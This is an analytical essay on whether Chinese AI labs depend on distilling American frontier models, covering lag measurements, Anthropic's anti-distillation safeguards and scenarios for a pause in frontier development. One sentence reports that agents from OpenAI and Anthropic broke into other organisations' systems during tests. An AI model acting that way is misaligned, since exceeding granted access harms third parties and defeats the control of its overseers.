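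The last step of Millidge's argument separates efficiency from progress, but a lab with a fixed number of chips can't fully separate the two. If a model needs many more attempts to learn a new skill, the lab can't use the chips running those attempts to teach it something else. American labs already have at least ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, so a loss of efficiency would also slow the Chinese labs' progress, though it would not stop it.

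### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Millidge's second step assumes that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond its starting point. Some researchers think it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

Suppose that before training, a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model could solve only A. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

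In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. If this holds for large models, it is the best argument that a teacher matters, because a follower without one would be limited by what its base model can already do.

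Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of task, and it learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But DeepSeek had distilled that starting model from R1. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can add something after distillation, which is not enough to support Millidge's argument.

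Evidence from larger models is incomplete. DeepSeek writes that R1-Zero developed new strategies by itself, but also that pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. The second statement is close to the sceptics' view. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% fits either account, because it measures single attempts. Cursor's Composer 2 is better evidence for Millidge's view, because reinforcement learning also raised its chance of solving a task at least once in several attempts. But that is far fewer attempts than the hundreds at which the base models in the 2025 study pulled ahead.

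The dispute is still open, but it may matter less in practice than it seems to. In a long task, leaving slightly fewer mistakes uncorrected can decide whether a model finishes at all. This greater reliability can look like a new ability, even though the base model might already have been able to do each step.

If the sceptics are right, a follower without a teacher would have to improve its base model to keep making large gains. It could pretrain a bigger one or find better data. Both are possible without Claude, but pretraining a bigger model takes the chips that Chinese labs find hardest to get.

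### What could replace the teacher?

A lab's own earlier models are the most obvious replacement for a stronger one. DeepSeek's final R1 trained on about 600,000 reasoning examples from an earlier stage of its own training, and generating all the fine-tuning data cost about $10,000 in computing. Similarly, each time Microsoft switched to a better base model or a run collapsed, it fine-tuned the new model on traces from the previous run and then continued training. About a million traces were enough to match the earlier model's performance.

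Once a lab has built its first successful reasoning model, it can generate its own cold-start data in the fields where that model does well. The main Chinese labs reached this point in maths and coding some time ago. An outside teacher model is most useful to them in fields where their own models still almost always fail.

A follower can also learn from other followers' open models, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Kimi K2.5. Nobody can cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded. However, running one over millions of problems takes a lot of computing, and a lab can learn only what the best open model can already do. Some open models may have gained part of their ability from Claude or GPT.

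Labs can also pay human experts to write training data, as American labs already do. Millidge points out that China has plenty of experts, but hiring them may be harder than he suggests. The labs Lambert visited had a low opinion of Chinese data vendors and did some of the work themselves. He told Shao that he doesn't expect these labs to pay for data in law, healthcare and finance, where experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to pull ahead in those fields.

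Follower labs can pay less for data by waiting to buy it. Shao recounts a conversation with a researcher in Beijing, who said that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars or more for specialised datasets, with a period of exclusive use. The researcher said Chinese labs wait two or three months for that period to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is a single anecdote, but if it is typical, it replaces dependence on frontier models' outputs with dependence on American labs to decide what data is worth making and pay for it first.

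The last substitute is data from a company's own products. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, visited most of the leading Chinese labs and argued in June 2026 that they distil because they are short of good data. He thinks independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need distillation most, because labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance, can use data from the rest of the business. He noted that Anthropic had not publicly reported catching any of the large companies distilling.

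That same month Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, and its count for Alibaba is now by far the largest for any company. Anthropic has also accused Xiaomi. If Anthropic is right, having a large business does not stop a lab from distilling on a huge scale.

But Xu allowed that the large companies might distil too. He claimed that they need it less, and counting exchanges can't test that. The better objection is that most product data, such as shopping records and videos, contains few worked solutions to hard problems in maths or programming. Microsoft, which has as much product data as almost anyone, says it kept customer data out of pretraining except where users had opted in or its agreements allowed it. It used public code for its coding tasks instead.

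Xu also thinks money can solve China's lack of a data industry, since the business is easy to enter and demand would create it. He expects that losing access to American models would temporarily set some labs back, especially the independent ones.

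## What happened to followers when access to frontier models was tightened?

Since 2024, frontier labs have hidden their models' reasoning traces, barred Chinese-controlled companies from using their models, withheld a new model from the public and blocked attempts to extract a model's reasoning. If followers depend heavily on frontier models, they should have fallen further behind after these steps. Their lag hasn't clearly grown after any of them. But followers often kept some access, and different ways of measuring the lag give results that differ by several months.

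### How far behind are followers?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The index puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

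The lag depends on when it is measured and what counts as a release. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, simply because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights, and counting from that release would cut the lag to between six and eight weeks.

This method also doesn't measure how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, against 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. Raschka places Ergo about three months behind K3.1 Pro, a gap of only 14 points. Moonshot could well need more than 93 days to gain the 31 points that separate K3.1 Pro from Fable 5.2.

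The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that using one set of benchmarks for all past models is a mistake, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. The gap looks small on a test that most models do well on, and large on a new test that only the latest models can handle.

The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures models by how long people take to do the tasks the models complete half the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* instead uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests.

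| Source | What it compares | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Five open-weight models at release, on general tests | 64 to 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, on its general index | About 3 months from January 2023 to October 2025; 4 months since January 2026 |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | The best open model (GLM-5.3) and closed models, on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
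| UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese open models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

The rise in Epoch AI's figure from three months to four is weak evidence that tighter access had an effect. A month is small compared with the differences between single releases, and one unusually good or late model can change an average that covers less than a year. The cyber estimates are no more precise. America's standards institute put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Barry puts it six to seven months behind.

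Mozilla also found that the length of task open models could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead, which is a good reason not to extrapolate very far. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

### Hidden traces and barred customers

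When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, and Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning. Hiding o1's full reasoning therefore didn't stop DeepSeek from catching up with it quickly.

This is some evidence that followers can do without a rival's traces, but DeepSeek may still have used other OpenAI outputs. o1's final answers were available, and Microsoft's researchers reportedly suspected people linked to DeepSeek of extracting data from OpenAI that autumn. R1 also weakened the restriction for other labs, because from January 2025 any lab could download it and generate full traces. After that, hiding the frontier models' traces deprived followers of only the best ones.

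On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that Chinese entities control or mostly own from using Claude, wherever the companies are based. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that the ban covered every Claude model and that Anthropic expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic gave legal, regulatory and security reasons, including the risk that its models would end up serving military and intelligence agencies.

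*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* measures the gap between American and Chinese models using Epoch AI's general index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The paper is from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. The figures are approximate readings from a chart, except for the last, which compares Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3.

| Date | American lead, in index points |
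|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| Mid-2026 | 5 |

The best American score rose by about 21 points between January 2025 and June 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month. At that rate, 3 points equal two to three months of progress, 9 points about seven months, and 5 points about four.

The lead was larger two months after Anthropic's bar than in January, but this is weak evidence that the bar worked. The January figure comes from just after R1's release, when the gap was unusually small, and the lead shrank again by mid-2026 while the bar was still in force. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

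The bar also didn't end the collection of Claude's outputs. All the campaigns that Anthropic has counted came to light after the bar took effect, and the counts have grown since. If Anthropic's attributions are right, labs still had a great deal of access. The rising counts don't prove that collection increased, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns.

The companies most likely to obey the restriction were ordinary customers, and some of them may have moved to Chinese models. Within hours, Zhipu (Z.ai) offered Claude users a toolkit for switching to its GLM-4.5. Such a restriction can therefore help a follower by bringing it customers and revenue.

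### A model that few outsiders could use

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. This restriction is a better test of followers' dependence on distillation than the bar on access, because far fewer people could query Mythos.

In July, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described K3 as a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule. At most, this was true of K3's general ability. In British and American government tests a week later, K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, the skill for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos.

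The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* adds that K3 also lagged far behind in maths, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. Claude's safeguards might explain the hacking gap but not the maths gap, because they don't block maths problems. Hidden reasoning might explain the maths gap, since a finished proof contains little of the trial and error that produced it. Moonshot may also have put less effort into maths.

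GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos, completing almost as many attacks on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Nobody has reported that Z.ai had access to Mythos, so a follower seems to have nearly matched a restricted model on one test without learning from it directly.

GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench doesn't show that Z.ai could do without a teacher model. Anthropic says Z.ai had another American lab's best model solve security exercises. If so, restricting Mythos removed one teacher but left a similar one available. The result may also overstate GLM-5.3's ability, because Barry's wider set of cyber tests puts it six to seven months behind.

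### Anthropic's October safeguards

The largest reported cut in access came in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes measures developed over the preceding months and gives early evidence that they reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

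Anthropic's measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning transcripts, which the company considers the most valuable data for distillation. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the measures control where that reasoning can go, block attempts to extract it and restrict accounts that keep trying. Anthropic says it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

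Only Anthropic can check these figures, and it can count only the harvesting it detects. If it missed some, the real reduction was smaller. Its figure for reasoning tokens is also weak evidence about other uses of Claude, such as writing software or building training tasks.

Even a cut of this size could leave a large distiller with useful data. At the lower rate used earlier, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have contained around 1.2 trillion tokens. If the cut applied equally to every lab, a similar campaign would now yield between 12 and 120 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set. The same percentage cut could hurt a smaller distiller much more. A campaign the size of the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, with 3.4 million exchanges, would yield only 0.3 to 2.6 billion tokens.

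It is too early to detect an effect in the lag, because only 52 days passed between Anthropic's announcement and Raschka's 3 December measurement. In that time, a follower that made no progress would have fallen 52 days further behind, and one that progressed at four-fifths of its usual speed would have fallen about 10 days behind its usual pace. Either change would be hard to distinguish from the variation among the five models in his list, whose lags differ by up to 111 days.

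K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the five, but Moonshot released it within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. People outside the two companies don't know when each safeguard took effect, so they can't tell how much of the model's training came after access was tightened.

### The reported switch to GPT-6 Astra

In late October, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had "relied heavily" on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released on 17 October. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* carries a Reuters summary of the report, which cites unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter.

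According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, sources said that Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed the Chinese labs towards OpenAI. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm the new claim.

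OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 44 days before DeepSeek's update. As with Fable and K3, that left enough time for fine-tuning on Astra's outputs but not for pretraining. Both models seem, from their names, to be updates of existing ones, which a lab can make without repeating the pretraining. Astra's outputs could therefore account for more of what was new in these models than Fable's could in K3.

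Moonshot may have been using both Claude and OpenAI's models, then relied more on OpenAI's as Claude became harder to use, rather than switching from one to the other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first attempts to extract its models' reasoning to early July, and OpenAI tied a core of that activity to people associated with Moonshot.

If the report is right, these labs still thought a frontier model's outputs were worth having after they became harder to get. The report would also explain how the labs' lag could stay short after Anthropic cut access. But it wouldn't show how much Astra improved either model, or whether Moonshot could have reached the same score without Astra.

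A test of writing style could provide some independent evidence. The detectors that Desai and colleagues used attributed most of Kimi K3's stories and articles to Claude. If they attributed most of K3.1 Pro's to GPT, that would support the report. If they still attributed most to Claude, the result would be harder to interpret, because Moonshot might have used Astra only for code and maths.

### What would separate the explanations?

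A steady lag after access is tightened could mean that followers don't much need the model they were distilling. It could also mean that they found another model to distill, are still using data they collected earlier, or have obtained more compute. These explanations have different implications for 2027.

| Why the lag stays steady | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Followers depend little on a teacher | The lag stays steady even if every frontier lab blocks extraction, including in new fields |
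| They moved to another teacher | The lag grows only once that teacher is protected too |
| They are using data collected earlier | The lag grows after one or two more releases, first in skills that frontier models gained after the cut |
| They have more compute | The labs that add the most chips keep up best, however much data they had collected |

K3.1 Pro's score is already some evidence against the third explanation. By Raschka's measure, no public proprietary model had matched it before 1 September, so any replies Moonshot collected in the summer came from models that scored lower overall than K3.1 Pro. Old data could still have helped with particular skills, but Moonshot must have added something, through its own reinforcement learning, a newer teacher or both.

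Comparing labs would be more informative than following one average. If followers depend on Claude, the labs that collected the most from it should fall back the most after the cut. Alibaba has by far the largest count, while ByteDance's founder reportedly banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. Both are rich Chinese companies that face American export controls, so a chip shortage would affect them broadly similarly. If Alibaba fell behind ByteDance in 2027, that would suggest it had depended on a teacher model, provided that ByteDance had kept to the ban and neither company had gained a large chip advantage.

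Amazon's Ergo is a rougher comparison. It was 175 days behind the frontier at release, although Amazon has plenty of chips. If the Chinese labs' lag grew while that of American open models stayed the same, tighter access would be a plausible cause. But it is not known which models, if any, Ergo was distilled from, and Amazon's models could improve for unrelated reasons.

The effect of tighter access may take a long time to show. Suppose that losing a teacher slows a follower to three-quarters of the frontier's pace. After a year it would be only three months further behind, which is still less than the difference between K3.1 Pro's lag and Ergo's. Delays at several labs at once would be convincing evidence sooner than one late release. Switching to another teacher can also hide the effect, for as long as one frontier lab is easier to learn from than the others. Followers can switch within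 a day, as MiniMax did, so a clean test probably requires all the leading labs to protect their models' reasoning at about the same time.

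## How fast would a follower advance if the frontier stopped producing new models?

A follower would almost certainly keep advancing, but nobody has measured how much more slowly. The question became practical in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In late September OpenAI said it was pausing much of the work on its most capable models.

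A slowdown of a few weeks matters little when followers are several months behind, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants a longer one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

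### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes him on this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China and to prevent unauthorised distillation.

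On this view a four-month lead allows a four-month pause, because the follower moves at the same speed whatever the leader does. But Anthropic has also written that Chinese labs' advances depend in significant part on American models. If so, those labs would slow down during a pause, and the same lead would allow a longer one. MTS Live's *America First* points out that some people warn that China would overtake a slower America while also saying that China progresses by copying it. Both claims can be true, but only if the dependence is partial.

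Amodei's critics disagree, often without saying so, about how fast followers would advance without new frontier models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he doesn't want to lose America's lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state-run newspaper China Daily called the proposal an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance". It also said American efforts to hold back Chinese AI had failed, citing DeepSeek and Kimi K3. If China Daily is right that Chinese labs do well without American help, Trump has good reason to worry about a pause.

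Qian says nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is already too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. Neither gives a figure for how much a follower would slow down.

### Three kinds of pause

If frontier labs stopped developing new models but kept selling the last one, a follower could keep learning from that model's outputs until it approached the same level.

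Frontier labs could also withdraw their last models from sale. They are less likely to do this voluntarily, since customers pay for those models. The Hindustan Times article estimates that Anthropic might give up 5–7% of its revenue through its measures against distillation alone. Followers would also keep the replies they had already collected and the open models they had downloaded.

Frontier labs could instead keep developing models in private and delay only the releases. A follower would have no new public model to learn from, as in a full stop, but the frontier would be moving away from it. MTS Live points out that slower releases need not mean much slower progress inside the labs. Epoch AI notes that frontier labs could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

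Amodei says he isn't calling for a halt to training, so a complete stop is more extreme than anything he proposes. It is still a useful starting point because it shows how far a follower could get by itself.

### A single setback or a slower pace

Losing a teacher model could set a follower back once (a level effect) or slow its progress for as long as it has no teacher (a rate effect).

Suppose a follower gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of models' ability. If losing its teacher delays it once by five months (a level effect), it falls about 6 points below where it would have been, then gains 15 a year again. If the loss instead halves its pace (a rate effect), it is 7.5 points below after one year, which is almost the same. After three years, the level effect still leaves it only about 6 points below, while the rate effect leaves it 22.5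 below.

Whether the follower would only be delayed or would advance more slowly depends on how distillation helps. Distillation may give a fixed boost, for instance by making the follower's computing three times as productive. Losing that boost would delay the follower, but its chips and methods could keep improving as quickly as before. Or each new frontier model may provide skills that the follower would otherwise have to develop itself, in which case the follower would slow down once new models stopped coming.

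The Institute for Progress (IFP) and Saif Khan estimate how many months further behind the Chinese labs would be without distillation, but their estimates don't cover whether the gap would then keep growing.

### A twelve-month pause

Suppose a follower is four months behind the frontier, close to recent estimates for the best open models. Both gain 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, so the follower starts 5 points behind. The frontier then stops producing new models for 12 months.

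Let s be the share of the follower's pace that comes from distillation. With s = 0.2, a follower without a teacher still moves at 80% of its old speed, and with s = 0.8 at only 20%. If the last frontier model stays on sale, assume for now that the follower keeps its full speed until it draws level and then continues at the lower speed. If access ends, it slows down immediately. For a lag of L months and a pause of P months, its lead over the frozen model at the end is

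last model on sale: 1.25 × (P − L) × (1 − s)

access withdrawn: 1.25 × [P × (1 − s) − L]

A negative result means the follower is still behind. The last column below shows where it would stand if the frontier had kept advancing at its old pace in private.

| Assumption | Follower draws level with the last public model | Compared with that model after 12 months | Compared with a frontier that continued in private |
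|---|---|---|---|
| On sale, s = 0.2 | After 4 months | 8 points ahead | 7 points behind |
| On sale, s = 0.5 | After 4 months | 5 points ahead | 10 points behind |
| On sale, s = 0.8 | After 4 months | 2 points ahead | 13 points behind |
| Access withdrawn, s = 0.2 | After 5 months | 7 points ahead | 8 points behind |
| Access withdrawn, s = 0.5 | After 8 months | 2.5 points ahead | 12.5 points behind |
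| Access withdrawn, s = 0.8 | After 20 months | 2 points behind | 17 points behind |
| Access withdrawn, level effect of 5 months | After about 9 months | About 4 points ahead | About 11 points behind |

In this example, a frontier that really stopped for a year would lose its lead in every case except the one where the follower owed most of its pace to distillation and also lost access to the frontier's models. In the other cases, the frontier would end up between two points behind, which is less than two months of progress at the old pace, and eight points behind, which is more than six months.

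If frontier labs instead kept developing models in private, the follower would overtake the best public model in most cases, but its gap to the frontier's real ability would grow from 4 months to about 6–14 months. People who saw only the public scores might think the follower had taken the lead.

No one has measured s, and the three values here are only illustrations. MTS Live suggests measuring what proportion of each non-American model's ability comes from public American models, and says its own argument is speculative without this. That measurement would be useful but wouldn't give s, because a lab that learned half its skills from Claude might have been able to develop most of them itself in nearly the same time.

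The result also depends on the starting lag. Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models is drawn from lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. With a seven-month lag, s = 0.5 and no access, the follower would need 14 months to catch up, so the frontier would still be ahead after a 12-month pause.

Published lags also measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level, whereas a pause would test how long the follower needs to reach the frontier's present level. scaling01 calls this second length of time the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It equals the measured lag only if the follower now improves as quickly as the frontier did over the same range of capability.

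A follower might not advance if the frontier stopped producing new models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in late November, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The frontier had recently jumped, so a follower would still have to cover that jump after the pause began. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, so not all of the 18-point difference reflects new progress.

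Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be roughly eight months after Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations. Tang's position at Z.ai gives him a reason to be optimistic, and his forecast assumed that American labs would keep releasing other models in the meantime.

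### A slowdown instead of a stop

The same arithmetic applies to a slowdown. Suppose the frontier halves its pace to 7.5 points a year. A follower that keeps its full pace will close a 5-point gap in eight months. But if half its pace comes from new frontier models, and these improve half as quickly, the follower will slow to three-quarters of its old pace and need 16 months. If 80% of its pace comes from them, it will need 40 months.

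If nearly all of a follower's progress depends on distilling frontier models, it will hardly advance once new ones stop appearing. The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese labs to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and suggests that China might not overtake even if the boat slowed. That would put s, the share of progress that depends on distillation, close to 1, which is hard to reconcile with how much DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved without a teacher's solutions.

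So in these examples, a lead of L months allows a pause longer than L months. If access also ends, the pause can be 1/(1 − s) times as long as the lead, which is 1.25 times for s = 0.2 and 5 times for s = 0.8. Amodei's rule is the special case where s = 0. Assuming this is cautious with respect to China, but it may make him too pessimistic about how long American labs could slow down.

### Diminishing returns near the last model

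A follower is unlikely to keep its full speed until it draws level, because a teacher's replies help less as the gap closes. Suppose instead that the pace it owes to distillation shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. It then draws level after

(L / s) × ln[1 / (1 − s)] months

With a four-month lag, this comes to about 4.5, 5.5 and 8 months for s = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After a year the follower is about 7.5, 4 and 1 points ahead, compared with 8, 5 and 2 before. Diminishing returns therefore matter most to a follower that depends heavily on its teacher.

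If distillation has only a level effect, it gives the follower abilities the follower would otherwise have reached five months later. If the last frontier model stays on sale, the follower matches it after four months, then stalls until month nine, when its own work would have reached that level anyway. The follower would overtake that model at the same time whether or not the frontier labs withdrew access.

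In practice the follower would probably stall for less time. A lab that has copied a skill can use reinforcement learning to improve it without first repeating the work it skipped. How much less time depends on how good a starting point a distilled model is for further training, and we can't infer that for models the size of Kimi K3 from experiments on small models.

A frontier model that stays on sale may remain a good teacher of programming, the skill most useful for building the next model, even if its developer hides its reasoning. ChinaTalk explains that a customer using Claude through the API can still see which tools it calls, and that most coding tools run on the customer's own computer. A follower can record the edits and tests that led to a working program, train on them, and then continue with its own reinforcement learning.

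### Ideas, data and staff

Followers get other help besides distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Besides borrowed methods and cheaper second-hand data, the term covers blog posts, gossip and stolen secrets. ChinaTalk thinks these bring the total help to somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

Followers would still make some progress during a pause. They could use every method already published, and would have more time to reproduce those they only partly understood. The frontier would also not move further ahead during the months a follower needs for a new training run.

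But new ideas would become scarcer, because followers could no longer learn from new frontier models what to try next. Epoch AI mentions a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough prompts others to start working on something they now know is possible. OpenAI's o1 may have had this effect for reasoning models. AI Under Heaven gives an earlier example from a source familiar with DeepSeek, who said that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

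Followers would also run out of second-hand data if American labs stopped commissioning new data. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes part of the Chinese lag to the wait for American labs' exclusive use of such data to end. Followers could buy the data already commissioned for a few months, but then they would have to pay for new data themselves. If the American labs kept developing models in private, they would still be commissioning data.

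A pause in releasing models differs in an important way from a pause in developing them. If frontier labs kept developing models privately, a follower would have no new model to distil, but could still benefit from the data, rumours and people that left those labs. Theft would also become more attractive, because the gap between public and private models would be wider. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls protecting secrets from Chinese espionage an obvious part of an American strategy.

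Staff moves probably matter less. Qian cites research that found that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. She also notes that DeepSeek's staff was about a twentieth the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025. She concludes that a brain drain wouldn't be large enough to matter during a pause.

But her figures describe a period when the American labs were advancing quickly. Qian says researchers like working there partly because they see frontier progress and have plenty of chips. A long pause would make those labs less attractive, and some researchers might leave for labs that hadn't paused. Nobody has studied this, because no pause has lasted long enough.

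### Labs that don't pause

All these calculations assume that every frontier lab stops producing new models. If only Anthropic stopped, followers could learn from OpenAI's and Google's models instead, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have reportedly already turned to GPT-6 Astra since Claude became harder to use. Because OpenAI's and Google's models would keep improving, a follower would catch up with Anthropic and pass it with little slowdown.

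Partly for this reason, Amodei's plan includes coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Alberto, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have expressed support for the proposal, but that falls well short of agreeing on when to stop and who would check compliance.

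Followers could also learn from each other. Once one of them overtook the frozen frontier, the rest could learn the most from its model, especially if it published the weights. The average follower would then advance faster than the table suggests. But this wouldn't speed up the leading follower much, because it would still have no stronger model to learn from.

### Chips during a pause

Chips account for much of the follower's pace that doesn't come from distillation. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. It expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore.

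Tom's Hardware reports that the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in late 2026, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of advanced chips. It also says the gap could grow to nine months if the measures against distillation work, but it doesn't explain where that number comes from, so I would treat it as a guess. The chip shortage and the tighter controls on outputs came at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any delay.

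China probably won't make its own computing power quickly enough to matter by 2027, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Huawei depends on advanced wafers from Taiwan's TSMC, and SMIC, the Chinese alternative, gets lower yields and worse performance.

A follower could slow down substantially. At the growth rates used earlier (fivefold a year for computing and threefold for methods), a follower whose computing only doubled each year would progress about a third more slowly, even if its teacher model were unaffected. If its methods also stopped improving, its progress would slow by about three-quarters in total.

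One speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said that the United States probably can't fully stop distillation, so it should make the rest of the training process as hard as possible by cutting off American computing power. This cutoff would matter more during a pause than before it. Once a follower has caught up with the last frontier model, it can't improve further by distilling, so any further gains depend on its own chips and research.

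### What analysts expect

ChinaTalk gives the most detailed published answer. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. It adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that the American labs keep private before release.

One of two American policies ChinaTalk considers would restrict what the labs can use, such as their computing power or AI systems that automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the American lead substantially, but probably not eliminate it. It argues that each step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

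The growth rates above support ChinaTalk's conclusion for a one-off cut in computing, but not for a limit on its growth. Halving a frontier lab's computing would set it back by about three months. A rule that froze its computing at the present amount would do much more damage, because only methods would still improve. Progress would fall to about 40% of its former pace for as long as the rule applied.

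The other policy makes labs test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk supposes that following closely is worth about six months to China. If American labs delay each release by another six months, Chinese labs also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries' public models may hardly change. The true American lead, counting private models, might even grow. This is plausible, but it assumes that followers can't make much progress on their own during the delay. Any that could would get closer to the best public model.

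ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months also gives a rough check on the table. If it is right, and losing the frontier's help sets a follower back by a fixed amount without slowing its later progress, a follower without access would take 13 to 14 months to reach a frozen frontier. After a 12-month pause, it would still be a month or two behind. The estimate depends on IFP's work with small models and could easily be wrong by several months, so it is too uncertain to plan a pause around.

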